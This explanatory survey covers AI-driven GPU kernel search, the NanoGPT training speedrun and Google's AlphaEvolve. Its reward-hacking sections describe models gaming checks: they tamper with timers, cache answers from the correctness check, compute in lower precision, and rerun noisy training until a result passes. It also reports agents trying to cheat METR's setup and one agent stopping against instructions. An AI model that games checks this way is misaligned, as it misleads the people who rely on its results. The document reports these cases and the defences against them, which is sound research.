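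Several groups, including Recursive and the coding tool company Cursor, have since run search systems on all 235 problems. Cursor reported a 38% speedup in April 2026 from a planning agent that directed many workers. As of 11 November 2026, the system described in *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Amazon, ranked first on the three public leaderboards it had entered.

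| Board | Score | Speedup over the baseline | Speedup of a kernel at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.823 | 4.04× | about 10× |
| L2 | 0.819 | 3.62× | about 10× |
| Quantization | 0.910 | 9.19× | about 38× |

The lead is not secure. Rival teams overtook Qu and colleagues on L2 on 7 November and on Quantization on 8 November. Qu and colleagues regained first place by making more of their kernels public.

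The kernels that scored 0.91 on Quantization still take about four times as long as the bound. The score measures progress from the baseline toward the bound, so when the baseline is very slow, even a mediocre kernel scores well. Qu and colleagues therefore had their agents maximize the speedup for most of the run. The amount of remaining speedup that is achievable limits how far such gains could compound.

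### How the leading system searches

All of Qu and colleagues' agents ran Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, with its weights unchanged. Each problem had an archive of every correct kernel so far. A controller agent read the archive, chose whether to build on an existing kernel or start a new design, and wrote one direction to try. A second agent carried it out, and a program outside the model checked and timed the result. More than a thousand agent sessions ran at once. The agents never saw official scores, but people used the public standings to decide which problems got more agents.

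The controller can build on kernels slower than the current best. On one low-precision problem, where the search had reached 9.71 times the baseline speed, the controller requested a new attention design that used the newest GPU instructions. The first version ran at 1.52 times the baseline. The second fixed a memory problem and reached 7.10 times, and the third, combined with the best other parts found so far, reached 13.97. The search eventually got to 27.36 times the baseline, and 93% of the kernels in its archive descend from that first version. One third of the 235 final kernels have an ancestor that was more than 10% slower than the best kernel at the time. Kevin's reward for early drafts serves the same purpose in training.

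Qu and colleagues compared the controller with a fixed rule that balanced promising kernels against neglected ones. With 24 hours each, the controller found the faster kernel on 35 of 38 problems. However, it had made 2.4 times as many correct attempts, and with the number of attempts held equal, it was ahead on only 15. It kept more agents busy but was no better at choosing what to try. Forcing agents to consult reference documents made no measurable difference.

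Kernels take little compute to score by the standards of machine learning research, but the speed of scoring still limited this large search more than the supply of ideas did. Early in the run, the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time even though jobs were queued for them, because each job reserved a GPU while its code was still compiling on a CPU. Fixes that included moving compilation elsewhere raised the number of kernels evaluated per hour 3.6-fold on the same GPUs.

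On each board, 73% to 85% of the total improvement came in the first 15% of the run. The system did worst on plain matrix multiplication and on complete layers, and two of its public kernels were slower than the baseline.

Qu and colleagues observe that on NVIDIA's newest GPUs, the results that reach expert libraries or top the public leaderboards come from searches with a fixed model, not from models trained to write kernels. This doesn't show that training on kernels is useless, because Kevin and the model in *Dr. Kernel* are far smaller than Claude Opus 5.5, and nobody has published a comparison of the same search using a frontier model with and without such training.

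### PyTorch and expert libraries as baselines

A kernel's measured speedup depends on the baseline. Qu and colleagues' kernels were 11.2 times as fast as `torch.compile` but 4.47 times as fast as NVIDIA's baseline. These speedups differ by a factor of about 2.5. A factor of about 1.2 arises because the team's own GPUs ran at a higher clock speed than NVIDIA's, and the remaining factor of 2.1 arises because `torch.compile` is slower than NVIDIA's baseline.

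*SOLAR* (2026) describes NVIDIA's tool for calculating the bounds and applies it to KernelBench. On average, PyTorch takes 4.3 times as long as the bound on single operations, 21.6 times as long on sequences of operations and 54.6 times as long on the third level. Most of the extra time on the longer tasks presumably goes to moving intermediate results to main memory and back, so a model can make the code much faster just by fusing operations. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the bound, so a kernel that is ten times as fast as PyTorch can still take ten times as long as the bound.

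Expert libraries are harder to beat. *CUDA-L2* (2025), a sequel to *CUDA-L1*, applied RL to matrix multiplication, the operation that NVIDIA's engineers have probably tuned the most. Across 1,000 combinations of matrix sizes, its kernels were about 22% faster than PyTorch's default. They were about 11% faster than NVIDIA's cuBLASLt library when it timed its candidate kernels and used the best one for each size. That gain is still useful because large models spend much of their time multiplying matrices. If multiplication took 60% of a training run and became 11% faster, the whole run would be about 6% faster, by Amdahl's law.

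Library routines are not equally well tuned for every use. In the summer of 2026, the GPU MODE community held competitions for fast linear algebra kernels, and some participants used AI agents. One contest was on QR decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix. According to *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), the winning kernel was 107 times as fast as a baseline that called NVIDIA's own routine. A gap that large suggests the routine was a poor fit for the contest's inputs.

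### Reward hacking

Kernel tasks have produced some of the best-documented cases of reward hacking. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced very large speedups from its AI CUDA Engineer, and outsiders soon traced one of them to a fault in the test. The program had reused memory that still contained the reference implementation's correct answer. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists this among the common patterns. A kernel that does nothing can still pass if the checker reads its output from memory that holds the correct answer. Other models wrote a real kernel but called a standard library function instead.

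Lin and colleagues rejected 589 of their own agents' submissions (14.5%) as hacks. The most common hack, found in 259 kernels, was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task specified and convert the result back. In 134 cases the code tampered with the timing functions. Another 100 kernels did part of the work where the timer didn't measure it, and 67 saved the answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs.

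To block these hacks, NVIDIA's test program changes the inputs' memory addresses between runs, checks that the timing functions are unaltered, and forbids parallel streams of work that the timer might not measure. A language model reads the code to look for subtler hacks, and a person reviews every kernel that might become a new baseline. The 14.5% figure includes only the hacks that these checks caught.

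Stricter tests can eliminate an apparent gain. When *KernelBench-Verified* (Qu et al., 2026) re-evaluated the best model on KernelBench under hardened conditions, its speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which means it was slower than PyTorch.

It is sometimes hard to say what counts as a hack. In *KernelBench-Verified*, human reviewers examined six kernels that language model judges had flagged. They accepted two that had the task's array sizes written into the code, because a human engineer would do the same to help the compiler. They rejected the other four, including one with a shortcut that worked only because the test inputs were all positive. The remedy was to stop telling the model the exact array sizes and the range of input values.

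For roughly the first third of the run on the low-precision problem with the slow ancestor, kernels on the search's best path timed several variants of themselves on first use and kept the fastest. Qu and colleagues later classed this as a hack and banned it. Removing it reduced speed by 6%, which the search soon recovered. On another problem, the fastest kernel ran at 5.73 times the baseline speed and passed every official test, but it failed on input sizes those tests didn't cover because its rounding errors grew with the size of the input. The repaired kernel ran at only 4.17 times the baseline, but its descendants reached 15.20 times. Here the extra check didn't hold the search back for long, and it kept the agents from building on a faulty kernel.

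### Kernels that pass the tests but give wrong answers

A faulty kernel can also pass the check without any hack. KernelBench's original check uses five random inputs of one fixed size. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that code with an error at the edge of an array may work at that size and fail at others, and that the allowed tolerance is often 10 to 1,000 times the kernel's actual rounding error. A test with varied sizes and a more precise reference caught all nine faulty kernels in a small controlled set and passed all 15 correct ones.

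*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) rechecked 2,638 AI-written kernels that had already been accepted as correct. KernelBench's standard check passed 93.7% of them. A stricter verifier rejected 1,487 of those that passed, more than half of the whole set. Some of these rejections depend on how much rounding error is acceptable, but 958 kernels failed a test that doesn't involve a tolerance.

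Testing on more random inputs helps only up to a point. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* reports an audit of the five highest-ranked kernels from the QR contest, all of which had passed every accuracy test there. The audit used the contest's own checker and input generator, with 1,050 test cases per kernel. It found that a kernel with a perfect record could still miss the accuracy requirement on new inputs from the same generator.

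Kernels in established libraries have bugs too. *Racer* (2026) describes a tool that symbolically compares what two kernels compute, without relying on sample inputs. The tool found 82 bugs among 2,408 kernels from 41 production-quality libraries. That is about 3%, but the two audits used different checks, so the figures don't show how much worse the AI-written kernels are. Qu and colleagues found no formal-methods tool that could model the newest instructions on a B200. The kernels their agents produce have a median length of about 7,000 lines, too long for people to read as fast as the agents write them.

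These errors matter more in RL than in a one-off test, because if the checker passes kernels that are fast but wrong, training teaches the model to write them.

### Kernels inside real models

*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee et al., 2026) tested whether gains on single kernels carry over to the models that use them. It took 384 tasks from 47 model architectures and used the kernels already shipped in production software as baselines. Five agents, ranging from a model trained by RL to winners of kernel contests, spent 6,900 agent-hours on the tasks. The researchers then put the winning kernels into complete models and ran the models on realistic requests.

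In isolation, the agents' kernels were 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the production versions. Inside complete models, the speedup was at most 1.25. Amdahl's law explains part of this. If a kernel accounts for a quarter of a model's running time, making it 6.6 times as fast makes the model only about 1.27 times as fast. The surrounding software also affects the speedup. In a model spread over several GPUs, a kernel that is 1.5 times as fast on one GPU can slow the whole model down, because computation and communication share a schedule.

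Only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly in the complete models without changes. Of the winning kernels for whole layers, 37% broke when the agent's own smaller kernels replaced the production ones underneath them. When the agents rewrote the layers on top of those smaller kernels, the number of correct winners rose from 45 to 80. Much of the failure therefore came from optimizing each piece separately, and basing the reward on tests of the pieces together can correct some of it.

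The agents also ranked differently in complete models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, matched or beat NVIDIA's Kernel Design Agents at every level when the kernels ran alone, but NVIDIA's system scored three times as high when they ran in complete models. Running a complete model for every attempt would give a better reward but take far more compute, so Oliaro and colleagues test kernels alone for quick feedback and in complete models for the final ranking.

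Generated kernels often fail without raising an error. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) classified 683 failures from six AI systems. In 257 of them, the kernel compiled, ran and returned an array of the right shape and type but with wrong numbers. Many of the working kernels ran at less than an eighth of the speed the hardware allowed.

Some AI-written kernels have nevertheless gone into production software. In *Kernel-Smith*, Du, Ge and colleagues (2026) combined evolutionary search with training. They ran long searches, picked the revisions that kept a kernel correct and made it much faster, and trained the model to make similar revisions. Code from this system is now in SGLang and LMDeploy, two open-source programs for running language models. Google has used AlphaEvolve to speed up kernels for training its own models. Qu and colleagues plan to put their kernels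 into serving software next, but they expect a smaller gain there than on the benchmark because serving software already uses well-tuned kernels.

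## The NanoGPT training speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss in the least total time. Contestants can shorten training with a faster kernel, which does not change what the model learns, or with a better optimizer or architecture, which reaches the same loss with less computation. They publish the code behind every record, so researchers can compare AI agents with people on the same problem, step by step.

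### The rules and the two tracks

Contestants race to train a model on eight H100 GPUs to a mean loss of at most 3.28 on unseen text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 27. The target in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) comes from Karpathy's 45-minute reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters.

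Contestants may not alter the streams of training and validation text, but they may change almost everything else, including the architecture. Because the loss varies between runs, they must submit enough runs to show that the mean loss meets the target at a significance level of 1%. Compilation doesn't count towards the time, so a rule from early 2025 bans extra compiler settings, which can save a few seconds of training but add more than half an hour of compilation.

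Machines also vary in speed, so the contest adds up savings instead of comparing raw times. In an example from METR (July 2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one contestant's machine took 86.74 seconds to run the code that held the 86.10-second record and 86.22 seconds to run the new code. The contest then subtracted this 0.52-second saving from the official record.

Jordan later created an optimizer track, which fixes the model, the data and the architecture. Contestants may change only the optimizer, its schedules, the initial weights and a few related hyperparameters. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach a validation loss of 3.28, so faster kernels don't help. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, calls this track closer to research because contestants look for the best method rather than the fastest program.

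### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

| Record | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 min | May 2024 | Karpathy's code, the starting point |
| 31.4 min | June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, a newer way of encoding word positions |
| 24.9 min | October 2024 | The Muon optimizer |
| 5.03 min | November 2024 | FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for fast attention patterns |
| 2.99 min | January 2025 | Several changes to attention and the optimizer |
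| 85.6 s | March 2026 | A tighter limit on the number of documents per batch |
| 76.3 s | by September 2026 | New connections between layers, a new form of attention |
| 39.9 s | by October 2026 | Several large changes at once |
| 6.7 s | October 2026 | Hints from a table of repeated phrases |

The record was still about three minutes in May 2025. Over the following year, dozens of contributions, most of which cut the time by 1% or 2%, brought it down to 79.7 seconds. In June 2026 Recursive's system reached 77.34 seconds, according to Yiping Wang (2026), although the list of records in Brunborg (2026), *N-gram hinted language modeling*, has no entry for that time. The Chinese company Caiyun then reached 76.3 seconds using two architecture ideas that its researchers had already presented at a leading machine learning conference, as TMTPost (2026) reported in *彩云科技*.

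The next big drop, from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds, came from a submission that made the network shallower, did more of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, changed the optimizer and added a table of 84.6 million rows for short token sequences.

Brunborg took the idea of a table much further, using the eight-GPU machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, to record which tokens follow each short sequence in a corpus of 37 billion tokens. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints help most with text that recurs only occasionally, which language models learn poorly. For example, the validation text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear between one and five times in the corpus. On passages like these, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, and Brunborg's has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. Most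 of the total gain, however, comes from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

The hints made training about six times as fast, a larger speedup than all the records since January 2025 combined. The contest can't show whether a much larger model would benefit as much, since such a model can memorize more rare text in its weights.

### Learning from less text and processing it faster

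A record falls either because the model needs less text to reach the target or because the machine processes the text faster:

$$\text{training time} = \frac{\text{tokens needed}}{\text{tokens processed per second}}$$

By a rough calculation from Jordan's figures, nearly all of the speedup by early 2025 came from learning more per token. The number of tokens had fallen from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, a factor of about 14, while the training time had fallen by a factor of 15, so the machine was processing only about 10% more tokens per second than at the start.

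The hardware-level work was still important. Karpathy's code was already efficient, and many of the later improvements added computation to every step, so each step would have taken longer without faster code. Some contributions also belong to both groups. FlexAttention cut the record time by 30% in a single update by making it practical to train on sequences of 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024, using attention that covers only part of each sequence.

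*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes about 19 seconds of the speedup in a later period to ten machine learning changes, such as varying the batch size during training, and about 9 seconds to six engineering changes, such as fetching data in the background and using a faster attention kernel. The two categories are again hard to separate, since one of the machine learning changes, wider use of a 16-bit number format, could also count as engineering.

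METR (April 2026) instead classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from, with help from Claude Code. Together, these records made training 31 times as fast. Techniques imported from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records. Once contestants had caught up with the published research, a third of the new records were inventions, although each gave a smaller speedup.

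### Muon

Jordan and other contestants introduced Muon in October 2024. Like other optimizers, it keeps a running average of past gradients. For each weight matrix $W$ this average is also a matrix, $M$, and it equals a product $USV^\top$, in which $U$ and $V$ contain directions and the diagonal matrix $S$ contains the strength of each direction. Usually a few directions are much stronger than the rest and dominate the update. Muon removes $S$, so that every direction counts about equally:

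$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t = U S V^\top, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, U V^\top$$

Here $G_t$ is the gradient, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\mu$ controls how long old gradients influence the average. The published version also adds a look-ahead term to the average. Lion, an optimizer that Google found by evolutionary search, moves every weight by the same amount. Muon similarly moves a whole weight matrix by roughly the same amount in every direction.

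Calculating $U$ and $V$ exactly at every step would take too long. Muon approximates their product with matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly. It divides the matrix by its overall size, so that no strength exceeds 1, and then performs five rounds that each change every strength $s$ to

$$3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

Suppose a matrix has two directions with strengths 10 and 1. The division turns them into 0.995 and 0.0995. After one round they are 0.70 and 0.34, and after five rounds they are 0.70 and 0.71, so the tenfold difference has almost disappeared. An exact calculation would give 1 for both. Jordan's group found by experiment that missing 1 by this much hardly matters, and it chose coefficients that strengthen weak directions quickly rather than coefficients that bring every strength to exactly 1.

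In the speedrun, Muon needed about two-thirds as much text as Adam, on which AdamW is based. It used less memory and added less than 2% to the running time. Its first version cut the record time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

Muon came from both theory and experiment. Bernstein and Newhouse had proposed this kind of approximation in a 2024 paper about an older optimizer, Shampoo, and Bernstein sent the contestants a draft. Jordan's group settled many of the details by trial and error in an earlier speedrun on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs on which a training run takes very little compute.

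Developers later used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese language models, and METR counts Muon as a breakthrough for that reason. Its use in these models is the best evidence that trying to improve a score on a very small model can produce a method that works on very large ones.

### What carries over to larger models

The case for the other techniques is weaker. Jordan used the contest's October 2024 code to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's code. Karpathy merged many of the contest's techniques into nanochat, and by January 2026 he could beat the original GPT-2's overall score for about $73, according to a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. Both results tested several techniques together, so they don't show which ones helped, and a model with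 1.5 billion parameters is still tiny by current standards.

Jordan expects some techniques to fail at scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. His example is logit softcapping, which keeps the model's raw output scores within a fixed range. This example is debatable because the contestants took the technique from Gemma 2, a family of Google models much larger than any in the contest.

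Other gains are specific to the contest. The March 2026 record in the table above came from fitting a memory limit to the typical number of documents in a FineWeb batch. A later contestant saved 0.24 seconds by ruling out impossible token sequences during validation, which lowers the measured loss without teaching the model anything. The rules allow these changes, but they are of little use to a company training a large model.

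METR cites research suggesting that the largest efficiency gains come from methods whose benefits grow with scale. A speedrun can't identify those methods because it measures every change at one model size, so a technique that helps a small model by 2% and a large one by nothing can't be distinguished from one that helps both.

### Reproducing known records

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), an early test of research agents, turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent receives the script behind one record and must reproduce the improvement that led to the next. The agent works either without help or with a hint, written as pseudocode, a plain-text description, or a short document in the style of a research paper.

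The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers. If the record fell from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes and the agent's script takes 28.8, the agent has recovered 2.6 of 6.5 minutes, or 40%. Across 6,840 runs, the best agents of the time recovered less than half of the human speedup, even though some of the hints described the human solutions in detail.

This kind of test is hard to interpret with newer models, because their training data includes information about the records. When METR had an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 start from the November 2024 record, the agent wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements and named one that a person had contributed a few weeks after that record. A fair test therefore has to start from a recent record.

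### Agents on the wall-clock track

By April 2026, the official list included four records that were each credited to an AI system and a human. *Aster* (2026) describes one of these systems, which cut the training time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations by improving how kernels load data from memory. Another system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the script's settings, a bug people had missed for months. METR judged all four contributions fairly shallow but noted that recent human records didn't look very different. It also noted that nobody had disclosed how many failed attempts preceded the successes.

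METR then ran its own agents to count the failures and measure the cost. Six models started from the 85.6-second record of March 2026, each with 32 H100s, up to five days and up to $10,000 for model use and computing. METR reran their solutions more than 40 times to separate real gains from lucky timings. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. The older models GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also reported gains, but these were all noise.

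METR interviewed two leading contestants and estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement. This estimate is very rough, but it implies that Opus 4.8 gave better value than a person up to a total budget of about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 up to about $2,300. With larger budgets, people achieved more for the same money. METR thinks its agents wasted compute on unnecessary experiments, although fixing that would probably not have made the final gains much larger. One contestant told METR that progress was limited by ideas rather than compute, and both had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

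The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 70% of them, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He most admired GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code, which the model arrived at by timing the parts of each training step. He rejected changes fitted too closely to the target loss of 3.28, such as freezing part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of it.

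Agents also tried to cheat in early versions of METR's setup, so METR put the timer and the loss calculation in files the agents couldn't edit and checked that the model was untrained when the clock started. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), which uses a modified version of the speedrun for RL, similarly counts any script that alters the validation tokens as a failure.

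### Prime Intellect's runs in May 2026

The optimizer track leaves out timing tricks and kernels, so it tests more directly whether agents can find better ways to train a model. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5.5 worked on the track for two weeks. They ran about 10,000 experiments using about 14,000 H200-hours, or roughly ten minutes per experiment on a machine with eight H200 GPUs.

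The track's reference version of Muon takes 3,500 steps. According to the repository *experiments autonomous speedrunning*, the best public record when the agents started was 3,225. Working independently at first, Claude Code reached 3,100 steps and Codex 3,296. In later rounds they could build on each other's results and on new public submissions. Claude Code finished at 2,930 steps and Codex at 2,950, ahead of the human record of 2,990.

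Claude Code's best recipe depended on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon from a public submission. Claude Code found this variant only because Prime Intellect had to restart the agent after it stopped working, and the agent then read the latest submissions again. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions during a run.

In a separate round, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, so the agents couldn't just recombine papers, public records and their own earlier results. Under that rule the agents had plenty of ideas, but none improved on the baseline.

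Poor experiments may account for part of that failure. The agents didn't always retune the learning rate before testing a new optimizer, and Prime Intellect suspects that they gave up on some good methods as a result. Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished decaying, even though much of the final improvement appears during that decay. The agents also kept adding components and rarely tested whether the old ones still helped. A thorough pruning of Claude Code's last recipe, which removed harmful parts and retuned the rest, saved about 20 steps.

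People also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or move an agent off a method it was stuck on. In the first round alone, Claude Code spent about 22 hours idle after stopping on its own despite instructions to continue.

### Eighteen models without the internet

Prime Intellect ran 153 attempts with 18 models for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026. Each attempt ran on a machine with eight H200s. The machines had no internet access, partly because the earlier agents seemed to have fixated on existing submissions. The models received a training script with a tuned baseline and were told only that a better method existed. The baseline took 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed in a human submission was 2,600.

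To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with random seeds it couldn't choose. A program accepted the claim only if the mean loss was below 3.27859, which is 0.00141 below the target of 3.28. With this margin, a recipe whose true mean loss is exactly 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand claims.

That figure implies that single runs of the same recipe vary with a standard deviation of about 0.0013. If an agent tried 100 useless changes once each, the best-scoring one would look about 0.003 better than it was, more than twice the margin. Some models had earlier exploited this variation by changing the number of runs until a result passed, so Prime Intellect fixed the number at eight.

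Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best result. These are some of them:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Share of gap closed | Days of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
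| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 saved 564 of the 690 steps between the baseline and the human submission. It also used fewer steps than the human record from May and both of the May agents, which could read public submissions. Some of those submissions may have been in Fable 5's training data, so it may not have found every improvement independently.

The exact ranking is uncertain. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one, for very different lengths of time. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, which is more than Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 at that point. The gap between these two models and GPT-5.5 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison with people may also be slightly unfair to the agents, because the human figure of 2,600 steps comes from a submission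 that was still under review and hadn't gone through Prime Intellect's stricter test. That test raised the baseline from the 3,250 steps accepted by the contest to 3,290.

### How strong and weak models handled noise

Almost all the models found similar ideas, including better-scaled updates, longer periods at a high learning rate, and weight averaging near the end of training. The models differed mainly in how they ran and interpreted experiments.

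Weaker models often rejected a whole group of methods after one run. They threw away gains too small to pass the eight-run test alone, although several together might have passed. They also treated their own bugs as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5, for example, twice abandoned a useful form of normalization because it had implemented the scaling incorrectly.

Stronger models tested borderline ideas with three seeds and did eight runs only when a record seemed likely. After adding a component, they retested the older ones and removed any that no longer helped. They also retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had already tried, and Fable 5 cut another 31 steps after one late retest. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that worsened results separately but improved them together.

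Prime Intellect's instructions gave the models an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the model measured the noise itself, and these runs tended to rank near the top of the results. In 42 runs, it also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed changes the loss slightly, because GPU arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two recipes on the same seed lets a model detect smaller improvements with the same number of training runs.

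Some models used small simulations to decide which ideas to test in a full training run. Kimi K3 searched for better coefficients for Muon's approximation, which it extended from five rounds to six. In its simulation, the new coefficients brought nearly every strength to within 0.1% of 1, while the standard ones left them between 0.68 and 1.13. But the real training run ended with a slightly higher loss, 3.2890 compared with 3.2868, and K3 dropped the idea. The approximation's precision was easy to measure but a poor guide to training, much as Jordan's group had found two years earlier.

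### No fundamentally new method

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. All the winning techniques resembled published ones, even though the models clearly understood the published techniques well. Blocking the models' access to papers made them only slightly more creative.

Prime Intellect doesn't know whether this reflects the models or the task. The task probably contributes. Combining known techniques with careful tuning was enough to close most of the gap, and an agent looking for the quickest route to a lower step count has little reason to risk days on an untested idea. But human contestants faced similar incentives on the wall-clock track, and by METR's count they still invented the main idea behind a third of the records set between January 2025 and March 2026.

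## AlphaEvolve and algorithm discovery at Google

While the NanoGPT speedrun is about training one very small model faster, Google has used evolutionary search to improve the chips, kernels and data centres behind its largest models. Its system, AlphaEvolve, uses Google's Gemini language models to write code changes, which can in turn help train later Gemini models. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the system and its first results.

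Google DeepMind had built two forerunners of AlphaEvolve. AlphaTensor (2022) used RL to find ways of multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications, but DeepMind never managed to extend it to other problems. FunSearch (2023) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a short Python function, a method that works for any problem whose solutions a program can score. But FunSearch needed millions of samples, each scorable within 20 minutes on one CPU, and larger language models did not improve its results.

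AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code in any programming language, and it benefits from stronger models. It needs only thousands of samples, so it can use around 100 hours of compute to score a single program. This makes it practical to score a program by training a model with it, which would take far too much compute with millions of samples.

### The loop step by step

Google applied AlphaEvolve to a matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini, among other uses. The kernel splits large matrices into tiles small enough for the chip to handle, and a rule in the code sets the tile sizes.

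1. An engineer supplies a working program and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, in this case the rule for tile sizes. The engineer also supplies an evaluator, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. Here the score was the kernel's running time on TPUs, Google's AI chips.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database to improve and a few others as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the engineer has provided, such as equations or papers.
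3. A language model proposes edits, each consisting of a passage to replace and the new text. The 2025 system used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large number of ideas and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator scores the edited program. It can start with small, easy tests, so that poor candidates fail before they use much compute.
5. AlphaEvolve adds the program and its scores to the database and starts again.

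The database has to keep varied programs as well as strong ones, because the best program so far may not lead to better ones. AlphaEvolve combines two standard methods for this. One keeps the best program of each type, with types defined by features such as length, and the other evolves several populations separately. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of database size with an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. It progressed faster at first with a database of 70 programs but soon almost stopped improving, while with 10,000 programs it got further in a long run.

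AlphaEvolve can evolve a program that searches for a solution instead of evolving the solution itself, and it did this for most of the mathematical problems. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. Early programs tended to be good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones at refining solutions that were already good.

### Which parts of the system matter

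Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to measure the effect on two mathematical tasks, matrix multiplication and packing spheres. Without evolution, the language models always received the initial program instead of improved ones. Another version left background information out of the prompt. On matrix multiplication, they also tried using only a small language model, evolving one function instead of the whole file, and preventing the models from improving their own instructions. Each change clearly worsened the results, averaged over three runs.

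*Simple baselines are competitive with code evolution* found that two simple methods matched or beat elaborate evolutionary systems on mathematical bounds, the design of AI agents and machine learning contests. Performance depended mainly on how people had set up the search space and what knowledge they had put into the prompt. The previous study also found that the prompt is important, but it reached a different conclusion about evolutionary search.

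Newer language models may explain part of the disagreement. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, make 25,600 independent attempts at a number theory problem posed by Paul Erdős. Without evolutionary search, the best attempt gave an upper bound of 0.380906, which improves on AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 because lower is better. On a GPU kernel, however, the same number of independent attempts did far worse than a search that built on earlier kernels.

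### Results in Google's data centres, training runs and chips

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory, its idle processors are useless until a job finishes. AlphaEvolve evolved the function that ranks the available machines for each job, and the evaluator was a simulator based on past workloads. If a job would take a share $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a share $m$ of its free memory, the winning function is

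$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

The two fractions penalize an uneven fit. A job scores −2.4 on a machine where it would take 20% of both the free processor capacity and the free memory. It scores −5.8 on a machine where it would take 10% of the free processor capacity and 50% of the free memory, so Borg would choose the first machine. Google tested the function on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it in all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google chose it over a deep RL system because it performed better and engineers can read and debug it.

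With AlphaEvolve's rule for tile sizes, the Gemini kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The engineers had collected input sizes from the kernel's users and used half for the search and half for testing. Since the rule only decides how to divide the work, a bad rule could make the kernel slow but not make its results wrong. The search took days, while engineers take several months according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

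AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster on GPUs, for a model Google was already running at scale. It edited code that a compiler had generated and already optimized, which engineers don't normally touch. The evaluator compared outputs on random inputs. Faulty kernels can pass that check, so human experts also confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

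In the fourth result, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Later-stage design software independently found the same improvement, so the edit probably made little difference to the finished chip.

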